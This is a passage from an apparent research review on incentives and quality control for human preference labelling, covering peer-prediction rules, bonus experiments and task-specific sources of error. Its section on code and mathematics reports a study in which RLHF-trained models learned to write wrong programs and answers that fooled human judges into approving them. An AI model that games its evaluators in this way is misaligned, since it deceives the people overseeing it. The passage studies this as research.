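Later rules make simple collusion unprofitable. One of them, correlated agreement, adds a point when two workers agree on the same pair and subtracts a point when one worker's label on that pair matches the other's label on a different pair. Workers who always give the same label then score zero. The rule catches workers who choose by length only if the company records each label as "longer" or "shorter", because their "first" and "second" labels vary from pair to pair and look informative. Workers who share a shortcut that the company hasn't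 thought of will still go undetected.

### Threshold bonuses and enforced agreement

Even when colleagues are honest, a worker may have reason to lie if the company pays a fixed bonus for reaching a certain score. The rules above give honest workers the highest average score, which is enough when pay rises steadily with the score. But Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that a dishonest strategy can have a lower average score and still be more likely to earn the bonus.

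One rule they examine, the peer truth serum, gives more points for matching on a rare label. With the wedding pairs, a match on A earns 1.54 points (1/0.65) and a match on B earns 2.86 (1/0.35). An honest worker averages 1.18 points per pair, and one who always chooses B averages 1.00. But the scores of the worker who always chooses B vary more, so that worker is more likely to reach a high cut-off. If the company pays a bonus for averaging at least 1.7 points over five pairs, the honest worker gets it 16% of the time and the one who always chooses B gets it 24%.

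Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, which statisticians call stochastic dominance. An honest worker must have at least as good a chance of reaching every possible score as they would with any other strategy, again assuming that others are honest. Honesty is then the best strategy whatever the cut-off, and for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one.

A company can get this guarantee by turning the score into a lottery. A worker who gets 60% of the available points has a 60% chance of winning a single prize. With only two outcomes, the strategy with the highest average score also has the best chance of winning. But the lottery adds so much luck that, with simple matching on 100 pairs, the result is ten times less sensitive to a worker's effort, relative to the random variation in scores. Running separate lotteries for small groups of pairs and averaging the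 results recovers some of the lost sensitivity.

Their own solution, enforced agreement, sets how many times each label can count. Suppose the company expects 65 A's in 100 pairs and a worker gives 80. For scoring, the company changes 15 randomly chosen A's to B's, then counts matches with another worker. Always choosing A no longer helps, because the company will change 35 randomly chosen A's to B's.

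| Strategy over 100 pairs | Expected matches, simple matching | Expected matches, enforced agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with 65 A's | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Always A | 65 | 54.5 |

The worker can't change the final number of A's, only which pairs get them. Honest labels put the A's on the pairs where another worker is most likely to choose A. Zhang and colleagues prove that honest labeling gives stochastic dominance for any target when there are two possible labels and workers' honest labels are positively related.

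The proof still assumes that the other worker is honest. If everyone always chooses A, each gets 65 matches, slightly more than an honest group would. A target of 50 A's removes that advantage in this example, because workers who always choose A would each get 50 matches and honest workers would get about 56.

With more than two labels, enforced agreement no longer gives stochastic dominance, so it doesn't suit scales with several grades or a tie option. It has also been tested only in simulation. Zhang and colleagues simulated workers who choose their effort to maximise their pay, using labels from two datasets, one on whether chemical compounds were suitable to make and one on the mood of tweets. On the chemistry data, enforced agreement with a threshold bonus achieved the desired effort at the lowest cost of any method they compared. Real workers would first have to understand why the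 company was changing their labels.

### How people respond to these rules

Burdea and Woon's experiment suggests that workers' understanding of a payment rule matters more than the rule's formal properties. They asked 470 Mechanical Turk workers to estimate percentages, including the chances of simple events such as dice rolls. One group received a flat fee, and another was paid under the quadratic rule. A third had a more complicated rule in which the stated percentage determined whether the bonus depended on the event or on a separate lottery. The researchers told the second and third groups that accurate reports gave them the best chance of the bonus.

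| Payment | Right first time on questions about the payment | Exactly correct percentages | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 72% | 59.5% | 11.3 |
| Quadratic rule | 73% | 61.6% | 11.3 |
| More complicated rule | 47% | 53.6% | 12.8 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Participants' grasp of probability mattered much more. In the flat-fee group, people who had done poorly on an earlier probability test were about 43 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than otherwise similar people who had done well. Attentive, numerate graduates were right about 87% of the time without any incentive. The quadratic rule seemed to help people without a college degree, but reading its instructions and answering questions about it took about 160 seconds, compared with 66 for the flat fee.

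The quadratic rule had a clearer effect on questions that people found harder to put a number on. Answers of exactly 50% were about 9 percentage points rarer than with a flat fee when participants judged their own factual knowledge, and 14 points rarer when they judged other people's. Answers under the quadratic rule were also more often on the correct side of 50%. Some people paid a flat fee were probably saying 50% to avoid thinking, which would also be a problem when workers rate their confidence in a preference label.

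The Bayesian truth serum has had mixed results. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were made up. Some participants were told that the truth serum scoring rewarded honesty, then competed for $25 bonuses based on their scores. They claimed to recognise fewer made-up items than a control group did, and about as many real ones. This held even when the researchers also paid 10 cents for every item a participant claimed to recognise.

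Lehmann points out that in most such studies, including Shaw, Horton and Chen's comparison of incentive schemes, researchers just tell participants that honesty pays. The studies therefore test whether people believe the claim, and the formula itself may make no difference. The claim can also be false, since honesty is only sure to pay best if others are honest too. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants saw their scores without an explanation and gradually claimed fewer made-up items. This is better evidence for the formula, but it comes from only 27 people.

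Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, failed to replicate an earlier study that had found differences between answers under the truth serum and answers under ordinary pay on four of seven opinion questions. They asked 706 people in Britain the same seven questions, on topics such as torture and free will, and found no significant differences, although one came extremely close to significance. Opinion questions resemble preference labels more than made-up names do, but they have no known answers, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that people had become more honest.

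Simpler rules may work better. In peer betting, a worker bets on whether an answer will be more or less popular than expected. For the wedding pair, someone who prefers A should bet that more than 65% of workers will choose it, and someone who prefers B should bet that fewer will. Lehmann describes an experiment in which researchers fully explained the payments but gave no hint that honesty was best. Participants did more unpaid work to gather information than people on a flat fee, though less than people whose pay depended on the correct answer. But a closely related rule had no effect on honesty in another study, and Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of these methods for practical use.

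There is no public evidence that any developer of AI assistants pays its workers by these rules. Zhang and colleagues mention preference labels for language models as a reason to develop such rules, but don't name a company that has tried one. Laboratories publish little about how they pay workers, so some may be using these rules privately.

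## What experiments on accuracy-linked pay found

The payment rules described so far assume that workers take more care when they are paid more for accuracy. In experiments, bonuses usually raised accuracy by a few percentage points when extra effort could improve the answers and the bonus was large compared with base pay. Otherwise they did little. There seems to be no published trial comparing accuracy bonuses with flat pay for workers choosing between two AI answers, so the evidence comes from other tasks, most of which had known correct answers.

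### Paying more for the same work

In a 2009 experiment by Mason and Watts on Mechanical Turk, workers completed more tasks when each one paid more, but the quality of their work didn't improve, according to Mao, Kamar and colleagues in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*. Mason and Watts suggested that workers who were paid more also came to think their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. Workers did try harder when they were paid per bundle of tasks instead of per task.

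In *Crowdsourcing Document Relevance Assessment with Mechanical Turk*, Grady and Lease (2010) had workers decide whether news articles were relevant to a search. Accuracy was 69.5% at both one cent and two cents per judgement, with 200 judgements at each rate.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) got a different result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. They paid workers $0.50 to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling errors. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would get another dollar however well they did. These workers found 1.3 more errors on average than workers who got only the $0.50.

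Fear of rejection may explain this. When a client on Mechanical Turk rejects a piece of work, the worker loses the payment and some of their approval rating. Workers rarely know how much is good enough, so they may do more to be safe when more money is at stake. To test this, Ho and colleagues promised some workers their base pay if they found at least one error, and those workers found 1.5 fewer errors than workers without the promise. Flat pay on Mechanical Turk therefore works a little like performance pay. Ho and colleagues think earlier studies found no benefit from higher pay because the tasks were easy or the instructions made it clearer how much work was enough.

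### When a bonus raised accuracy

Another group in the proofreading experiment could earn the extra dollar only by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found. Like the group with the unconditional bonus, they found 1.3 more errors than workers with no bonus, but their pay averaged $0.97, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional group. Each additional error cost about 36 cents with the conditional bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one. The experiment had 1,000 workers in six groups, and these gains only just reached statistical significance. In a second round with new workers, the conditional bonus led to a gain of 1.2 errors.

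The second round also varied the target. A target of 25% worked about as well as one of 75%, but a target of 100% did not produce a significant gain, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers who needed to find five errors found 1.9 fewer than those who needed to find 25% of what others found, although the two targets were nearly the same in an article with 20 errors. Workers with the percentage target couldn't tell when they had reached it.

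The size of the bonus mattered more. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect. On average, each extra dollar led workers to find 1.4 more errors, and most of the gain came before the bonus reached its largest size. A very small bonus may even hurt performance. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answering 50 IQ-test questions did worse with a tiny payment per correct answer than with none.

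This may explain the results of Shaw, Horton and Chen, who compared fourteen financial and social incentive schemes in 2011 and found little difference between most of them. Their accuracy bonuses were only three cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents. The summary of their paper, *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, reports that workers did best when their pay depended on anticipating other workers' answers. Of the four performance-pay schemes, only the one that penalised workers for disagreeing with others differed significantly from ordinary pay. With so many schemes in one study, one or two could stand out by chance.

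Ho and colleagues tried the $1 bonus on three more tasks. Workers judging whether two images were identical got more pairs right with the bonus than with any other form of pay, including a guaranteed $1.50. But the bonus made no significant difference when 220 workers copied out handwriting or when 400 transcribed short recordings of people with heavy accents. Workers who spent longer on proofreading and image comparison did better. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found in proofreading and 0.17 more pairs right in image comparison. In the other two tasks, time spent was unrelated to quality.

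Ho and colleagues therefore recommend running a small pilot on flat pay and plotting work quality against time spent. If slower workers do no better, a bonus is unlikely to help. The pilot is cheap but imperfect, because slower workers may also be more skilled or conscientious. It also requires measuring quality, which is hard for preference labels. A developer could use answers to golden questions or the match rate on repeated pairs, though both have weaknesses.

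### Clear instructions compared with a bonus

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) varied both pay and instructions. The study asked 307 people on Prolific whether each of 100 photographed building entrances was barrier-free for a wheelchair user. Half could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 base pay if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. One third of participants received detailed rules, one third received incomplete rules, and the rest received only the general standard that wheelchair users must be able to enter without help.

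The bonus raised average accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%. Giving people detailed rules instead of the general standard raised it from 74.9% to 85.6%. People with both the rules and the bonus reached 86.7%. The bonus had a significant effect only among people with the detailed rules.

The extra accuracy was expensive. A worker who is right 80% of the time has about a 68% chance of earning this bonus, so on average it adds roughly £2, or 45%, to the £4.50 base pay. The gain in accuracy makes each label only about 14% more informative, by the signal measure used earlier for confidence filters. Buying 45% more labels at the old rate would have been better value, as long as there were more items to label.

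People given the detailed rules had an advantage partly because they learned from them how the researchers defined the correct answer. One of the researchers had labelled the photographs using the same rules, which included a requirement that ramps have a handrail. Someone given only the general standard could reasonably call a ramp without a handrail accessible and be marked wrong. Similarly, a company that asks workers which answer is "more helpful" can tell them how to weigh accuracy against length, for example. It will probably get more uniform labels, but they will reflect its own weighting more than the workers'.

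### Two large recent trials

Two newer, much larger experiments reached opposite results. Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues (2024), in *How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online*, showed each of 3,999 people in Britain one Facebook-style post about science. Participants could search the web before rating the post's scientific validity from 1 to 6. The researchers scored the ratings so that 6 was the most accurate and random answers would average 3.5.

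People on an ordinary fee averaged 3.87. Those offered double the fee for a correct judgement averaged 4.22, and those who had only read that about seven in ten earlier participants answered correctly averaged 4.01. Telling participants that their ratings would help others had no significant effect.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Participants earned £1.95 for ten tables, and half were told that the most accurate 10% would get another £0.75. Offering the bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, on the number of errors people missed or on the number of correct figures they wrongly rejected.

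The difference in results is less surprising given how much the bonuses differed. A 10% chance of £0.75 is worth 7.5 pence on average, or about 4% of the fee, whereas Ronzani and colleagues doubled the fee for a correct answer. The next table compares the main trials.

| Trial | Task | Bonus | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Finding 20 spelling errors | $1 on a base of $0.50 | 1.3 more errors found |
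| Ho and colleagues | Spotting differences between images | $1 on $0.50 | Significant gain |
| Ho and colleagues | Copying handwriting | $1 on $0.50 | No significant change |
| Ho and colleagues | Transcribing accented speech | $1 on $0.50 | No significant change |
| Laux and colleagues | Judging wheelchair access | £3 on £4.50 | 78.2% to 80.1% |
| Ronzani and colleagues | Judging science posts | Double the fee | 3.87 to 4.22 out of 6 |
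| Beck and colleagues | Checking AI-supplied figures | £0.75 on £1.95, for the top 10% | No meaningful change |

In all the trials that found a gain, successful workers earned at least two thirds more than base pay. But large bonuses produced no gain in the handwriting and speech tasks.

### Bonuses for judging AI answers

Researchers who collect judgements of AI output often pay bonuses but rarely test whether the bonuses help. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), workers ranked 13 AI outputs at a time and received at least $5 extra per round, depending on the quality of their work, but there was no comparison group without a bonus. Liu and colleagues offered everyone the same bonus in the golden-question experiment described earlier, so they could not measure its effect.

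*Believing without Seeing* (2025) used a more elaborate scheme for people who judged answers with the help of AI-written explanations. Each correct response added ten cents to a bonus fund, each wrong one removed ten cents, and "unsure" left it unchanged. The fund could not fall below zero, so participants with an empty fund lost nothing if they guessed wrong. A timer also prevented people from answering before they had time to read the explanation. Again, all participants were paid under the same scheme.

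*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of crowd workers making decisions with AI help. The search for studies ended in November 2023. Of these papers, 52 mentioned a bonus, but only 12 discussed what effect the incentives might have had, and eight did not mention incentives. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amount. The few studies that varied the payment had different results. One found that rewards changed how much people over-relied on AI, while another found that the amount at stake did not affect their trust in a model. These studies used different tasks and measures, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

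### Effort, time and who takes part

A bonus for clear explanations can lead workers to explain more without making their answers more accurate. Grady and Lease offered two cents on top of a one-cent base for "good work with good explanations" and paid it to anyone whose reasoning was clear, even if the judgement was wrong. The average comment grew from 12.7 to 28.1 characters, and workers commented about twice as often. Accuracy was 64%, compared with 70.5% in an otherwise identical batch without the bonus. That drop could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the bonus improved accuracy.

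The explanations may still have been useful for finding good labels. Workers were right in 17 of the 23 cases that earned the bonus (74%), compared with 63% of the other cases. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence. Reading the comments and paying the bonuses took one researcher an hour.

Laux and colleagues found that people who could earn the bonus spent 27% longer on each image, 3.14 seconds instead of 2.47. Over 100 images, this adds up to about a minute of extra work, with a gain of two percentage points in accuracy. A gain that size raises a typical person's chance of the bonus from about 62% to 68%, which adds roughly 17 pence to their expected pay.

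In the science-post experiment, the bonus raised the share of people who reported checking other sources by four percentage points, but 85% of those offered it still didn't check. People who checked scored 0.54 points higher on average, so the extra checking can account for only about 0.02 of the 0.35-point gain. Most of the improvement probably came from reading the post more carefully, though some people may have tried to guess what the researchers thought.

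Payment can also affect who does the work and how much of it each person does. Grady and Lease's bonus batch had 38 workers, while the other batches had between 64 and 72. Workers may have stayed longer to earn more bonuses, so that fewer people produced the labels. But the batches did not run under controlled conditions, and some workers took part in several. Ho and colleagues assigned workers to payment schemes at random and found no significant difference in how many finished, so in their short tasks the bonus doesn't seem to have driven people away.

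Workers also drop out for reasons other than money. Mao and colleagues paid people on Mechanical Turk to search graphs of starlight for signs of planets, a task volunteers had already done for the Planet Hunters project. Pay depended on the number of graphs, the time spent or the number of marks made, but never on accuracy. A significant share of workers said they stopped because they worried about the quality of their work. With suitable pay, the paid workers were about as accurate as the volunteers and perhaps faster.

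*Personalized Feedback Versus Money* (Ye, Reinecke and Robert, 2017) used a task closer to preference labelling, because the answers were a matter of taste. Participants saw 30 websites for half a second each, rated their visual appeal on a nine-point scale, and then rated them all again. The 29,999 volunteers took part to see how their tastes compared with other people's, while workers from Mechanical Turk were paid $0.80. The two ratings of a website differed by an average of 0.85 points for volunteers and 0.95 points for paid workers.

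The volunteers were slightly more consistent, but the two groups had chosen to take part for different reasons, so the gap doesn't show that money made people careless. The main statistical test also treated each person's 30 pairs of ratings as independent, which makes a small gap look more certain than it is. Paid workers with strong records on Mechanical Turk were as consistent as the volunteers, at 0.86, and adding the personal feedback to the payment made no significant difference. A developer who wants consistent opinions can probably gain more by choosing workers well than by replacing pay with feedback.

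Beck and colleagues also found that who took part mattered more than the bonus. Participants with more negative attitudes towards AI caught more of the planted errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

### Why a bonus can fail

Some workers are already doing their best without a bonus, which Beck and colleagues think may explain their result. Their participants spent longer on each screen than expected, and some sent messages saying how motivated they were. In the handwriting task, workers on flat pay already copied 95.2% of words correctly, which left little room for improvement. Workers who fear rejection or the loss of future work may already have been working nearly as hard as they could before anyone mentioned a bonus.

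Some workers can't do better however hard they try. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of planted errors that were simple typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong unless they knew about two ways of measuring emissions from electricity. Total time on the task was almost unrelated to accuracy, which by Ho and colleagues' rule suggests that a bonus would not help. The evidence isn't entirely consistent, because slower people were more accurate in an analysis that divided participants into four groups by speed and adjusted for other differences. A worker who can't program similarly lacks the knowledge needed to compare two pieces of code.

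Workers may also not know what the company will reward. This could be why the bonus in the wheelchair-access study worked best with detailed rules, since people given a vague standard could not have known that a missing handrail mattered. A vague target can still be useful if the task is clear, as in proofreading, where everybody knows what a spelling error is. Preference labeling is much more like the wheelchair task with the vague standard. Kaur and colleagues found that only five of 97 papers discussed how the researchers had explained the payment to participants.

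Finally, the reward may be too small or too hard to get. A prize for the top 10% gives little encouragement to workers who expect to be average, and those near the middle cannot know how much better they would need to be. The same was true of the proofreading task's target of finding every error.

Half of Beck and colleagues' participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong, and they made significantly fewer corrections than the other half. A few seconds of typing changed behaviour more than the chance of a £0.75 reward did. A labelling interface that requires a written reason only for some choices could bias labels in the same way.

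### Side effects

A bonus for correct answers rewards workers for guessing what the company thinks is correct. Ronzani and colleagues acknowledge this risk and tried to reduce it by choosing little-known claims, balancing posts that denied climate change with one predicting imminent human extinction, and wording the instructions to hide their own views. A company that pays for agreement with its researchers' preference labels has a harder problem, because its own preferences determine the bonus. A worker who likes short answers but has noticed that the researchers favour long ones will earn more by choosing the long ones. The labels will then look more accurate but contain less information about what people want.

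Refusing to pay for rejected work has the same effect and is harsher, since workers can lose money they thought they had earned. The proofreading results suggest that the threat makes people work harder. But a company that rejects preference labels for disagreeing with its own will also punish some honest workers. Grady and Lease accepted all work but delayed approval to give the impression that they were reviewing it carefully. They also pass on advice from the researcher Omar Alonso to pay every worker and exclude the bad ones from later batches, which costs little and avoids arguments.

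Some researchers have misled participants about bonuses. In one study that Kaur and colleagues describe, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive $2 for thorough work, but paid it to everyone. A company that employs the same workers every week would find it hard to keep this secret, and workers who found out might not believe the next offer.

Base pay also needs to be reasonable without the bonus. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) paid workers a flat $0.25 for each pair of AI answers and $6.50 for a qualification round of 24 pairs. The target was $15 an hour, based on an estimate that a comparison takes at most a minute. At that rate, someone who takes two minutes to check the facts earns $7.50 an hour, while someone who decides in 30 seconds earns $30. A bonus must outweigh this reward for speed to encourage extra care. Hourly pay would remove the reward for rushing,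 but also the incentive to work quickly. Pay can be far lower. Laux and colleagues cite a 2023 report that Kenyan workers labelling violent and sexual texts for OpenAI earned less than $2 an hour.

Mao and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Yin, Chen and Sun in which the size of a performance payment did not by itself affect quality. But when the payment changed between two tasks in the same session, quality rose after an increase and fell after a cut. A company that starts a project with a generous bonus may therefore get less careful labels when it reduces the bonus, even if the lower amount would have been enough at the start.

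## How results depend on the type of task

In the pay experiments, a bonus helped people find spelling errors but didn't help them transcribe accented speech. How well other methods of quality control work also depends on the task, because bad labels have different causes when workers check a fact than when they choose the friendlier of two replies. The next table gives the likely main cause of bad labels for five kinds of judgement.

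| Judgement | Likely main cause of bad labels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Workers don't look things up | Good |
| Code and mathematics | Workers can't tell which answer is right | Good for code, thin for mathematics |
| Summaries | Workers overlook things | Moderate |
| Open conversation | No single right answer | Moderate |
| Harm | Carelessness on clear cases, different standards on borderline ones | Weak |

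### Facts

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to mark errors in AI-written news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the AI models write some answers confidently and others cautiously. They also checked about 60 answers in each style themselves. The table shows how often the crowd workers and the researchers marked a factual error, excluding refusals.

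| Style of answer | Workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. The researchers knew what they were testing, and their sample is too small to show that confident answers contained more errors than cautious ones. But chance can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

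The workers were clearly reading the answers. In an earlier part of the study, the team slipped in answers to a different prompt, and workers rated these below the proper answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them would have passed an attention check. But they probably weren't looking much up. Although their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, which they had to check for seven kinds of error. At the study's median pay of over £13 an hour, £0.60 covers less than three minutes of work.

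Preference labels probably contain even less information about accuracy. When another group rated the overall quality of each answer, a refusal lowered the rating far more than a factual error did. Confident answers also got higher ratings (correlation 0.68). Asking more workers wouldn't fix this, because they would mostly trust the same confident answers. Google DeepMind's fact-checking study did better by showing workers search results.

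### Code and mathematics

An assistant can learn to exploit what its judges fail to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with ten students who knew Python well. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a difficult problem, and they could run it and write their own tests.

The team had too few human judgements to train a reward model for code, so it instead rewarded the AI model automatically whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. It used two tests because students in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

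After this training, the model's programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but the students approved them 14 percentage points more often. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a student wrote.

Lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The students spent slightly longer on the new programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. They also had a strong incentive to be right, since a confident judgement earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. The study had no group without a bonus, so it doesn't measure the bonus's effect, but the bonus clearly didn't prevent the errors.

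The payments also made the students' stated confidence unreliable. Someone who thought a program had a 50% chance of being correct would earn $2 by saying so, but $5 on average by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their payment rule didn't reward students for reporting their confidence honestly.

In a second task, 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 3,700 words, too long for most people to read in that time. The team trained a model using a reward model based on votes from the public site Arena. After training, people accepted 70.2% of the model's wrong answers, up from 46.7% before. The participants were experienced readers, so they mainly lacked time. A company that sets a tight time limit can therefore leave capable workers unable to tell which answer is right.

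These experiments used small models that are now old, and the result for code is only just statistically significant. They also tested judgements of single answers, not preference labels. Human judges have provided less evidence on mathematics, partly because a computer can often check the final answer. People are still useful for judging whether an explanation is clear, or whether a proof is sound when no formal version exists.

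### Summaries, conversation and harm

A summary is easier to check than a general factual claim because the worker has the original text. Even so, workers in a study by Hosking and colleagues marked only 5.0% of ordinary answers as misrepresenting material in the request, while the researchers found this error in 15.2%. These figures combine summaries with the other two tasks, so the rates for summaries alone could be different.

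In OpenAI's 2020 project on summaries, researchers agreed far more often on cases they had discussed, which suggests that some disagreement comes from people overlooking things. People also disagree about priorities, such as whether accuracy matters more than coverage.

In open conversation, differences of taste are probably more important. Even workers who had passed attention checks agreed little more often than chance on which of two arguments was more persuasive. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark that tests when an assistant should apply a user's stored preferences, gives the example of formal messages, where some people may find a distinctive layout easier to read while others think it is inappropriate. More effort or knowledge wouldn't settle this disagreement.

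Judging harm seems to involve both very easy and very hard cases. University students agreed more often on harmlessness than on helpfulness. In Meta's Llama 2 data, the safety reward model matched workers on nearly all pairs where they reported the strongest preference, but on only slightly more than half of those where they reported the weakest. A wrong label on a clear case is probably careless, but on a borderline case, such as whether to answer a question about drugs, people may have different standards. The match rates can't show whether they disagree about values or are unsure.

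### The same pairs in two formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tried to separate how the answer pairs, the workers and the question format each affect disagreement. They took 720 pairs from Anthropic's published data, half about helpfulness and half about harm. Two students from a group of 33 in computer science judged each pair twice, at different times and in different formats. In one format, they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers, chose one or neither, and stated how much better it was.

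The format made little difference to how often the students agreed. Two students gave the same preference on 59% of pairs when they compared the answers directly, and on 54% when their preferences were calculated from separate ratings. Kappa was 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for ratings, which gives little support to the common belief that comparisons are more reliable.

But a student's preferences in the two formats matched only 60% of the time. Serious disagreements also tended to fall on different pairs, with an overlap of 0.25 between the two sets, where 1 would mean identical sets. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the individual pair.

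The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because nobody in this comparison judged the same pairs twice in the same format. Much of the mismatch could come from people changing their minds. In the three-day repeat test, which kept the same format, people matched their earlier choices only 68% of the time.

Low overlap is also expected with two workers per pair. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are always hard, and two workers seriously disagree on 40% of those but on only 5% of the rest. Two rounds of labelling would then have an overlap of only 0.28, even if the format had no effect.

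The researchers also used small AI models as labellers, taking the answer to which each model assigned a higher probability as its preference. Most pairs of models agreed strongly, with kappas above 0.8, but the models agreed only moderately with the students. Agreement between AI models is therefore poor evidence that a label is right, although much larger models' labels may be closer to people's. The study doesn't report results for helpfulness and harm separately, so we can't tell from it whether the causes of disagreement differ between them.

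### Specialist labellers

When workers lack the knowledge a task requires, one remedy is to hire people who have it. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA hired software engineers to judge code and science graduates to judge science. About a quarter of the code workers were in the United States, 20% in India and 15% in Egypt. Of the workers judging general questions, 57% were in the United States. Workers could search the web but couldn't use AI models.

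NVIDIA instructed workers to prioritize helpfulness, then correctness and clarity. They were to consider length only when two answers were otherwise tied, and then to lean slightly towards the shorter one. But the answers they chose were longer on average in every part of the data, especially for code.

Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on each part and tested them on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. The right answer is longer or has more formatting than the wrong one in the benchmark's easy pairs, and the reverse is true in its hard pairs.

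| Labels used for training | Extra length of chosen answers | Accuracy on easy pairs | Accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| Science | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| Code | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% |
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% |

The reward model trained on code labels did best when the right answer also looked better, but barely beat guessing when the right answer looked worse. This doesn't show that the engineers judged code badly, because NVIDIA had asked them to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, and a well-commented program is longer. The four parts also differ in size, prompts and workers, so length may not be the only reason for the gaps.

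Training an assistant can greatly amplify a small preference for length. When Wang and colleagues used a reward model trained on all the English labels, the assistant's answers became about three and a half times as long. With the multilingual reward model, their length hardly changed. When asked for a folk tune, the assistant trained with the English reward model also explained the musical notation, recommended software and gave tips on composing. Wang and colleagues suggest that beginners might welcome this. The assistant's scores from AI judges also rose a lot, but the workers who supplied the labels had never compared answers anywhere near that long.

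The HelpSteer3 results don't show how much specialist knowledge improved the labels, because generalists didn't judge the same code pairs. On RM-Bench's code questions, a reward model trained on the code labels was 65.5% accurate, compared with 68.5% for one trained on the science labels and 63.1% for one trained on the general labels. A direct test would give the same code pairs to specialists and generalists, then run the programs to see who was right.

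Appearance may also have influenced judgements in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026). When participants rated comments on offensive language sentence by sentence, they found a human's and an AI model's about equally accurate. Overall, however, 43.9% preferred the AI's set of comments and 23.4% preferred the human's. The paper attributes this preference to the AI's style and structure, but participants also rated the AI's suggested corrections higher in six of seven surveys, so some may have preferred its comments for their substance.

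Clearer instructions can help limit the influence of style. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), people with science or engineering degrees saw the correct answer alongside the two responses. They judged correctness first and used length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. They could also call a pair a tie or say they couldn't judge it. This procedure is sensible when a reference answer exists, but the paper used it to audit results and didn't test it against looser instructions.

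When training a model, a developer can also allow for the limits of workers' judgment. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well a worker could be expected to judge each pair. In its tests, the resulting models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy. The method requires the developer to estimate which pairs are too hard for which workers.

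### Correcting examples instead of training on comparisons

Developers usually train an assistant to imitate example answers before they train it on preferences. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, asked whether unreliable comparisons would be more useful for correcting those examples. They recruited online workers and deliberately gave them little time:

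1. Workers wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, spending one to two minutes on each.
2. The team trained one model on each half of these answers, and each model wrote new answers for the half it hadn't seen.
3. Workers took 30 to 60 seconds to compare each original answer with the new one.
4. The new answer replaced the original if the worker preferred it, up to a limit of 10% of the examples per round. The most confident choices had priority.
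5. The team trained the assistant again from the beginning on the corrected examples.

One worker explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest that doesn't appear on maps. Another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation.

For comparison, the team used the same number of judgements per round for direct preference optimisation. After two rounds, correcting the examples had improved the assistant more. Direct preference optimisation improved it either slowly or quickly before stalling, depending on how far the settings let the assistant move from its starting point.

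Ye and colleagues think that this limit causes the problem. When comparisons are unreliable, preference training needs a tight limit to stop the assistant from learning the workers' mistakes, but the same limit stops it from unlearning the errors in its original examples. Retraining on corrected examples doesn't need such a limit.

The human experiment only partially tests this explanation, because the comparisons were fairly easy even under time pressure. The hurried examples also left a lot of room for correction, and the team used GPT-4o to judge the results. In simulations with reliable examples and comparisons, preference training worked well and the corrections were unnecessary. Correcting examples is therefore most justified when a company has poor examples and can't easily get better ones.

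The simulations also tested a confidence filter on mathematics problems, with a small AI model as the unreliable judge. After one round of preference training, the assistant solved 32% of the problems when trained on all the judge's labels and 36% when trained on only the most confident 15%. The filter reduced the damage, but preference training still gave little or no improvement over the assistant's starting level.

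### One bonus and one filter on two tasks

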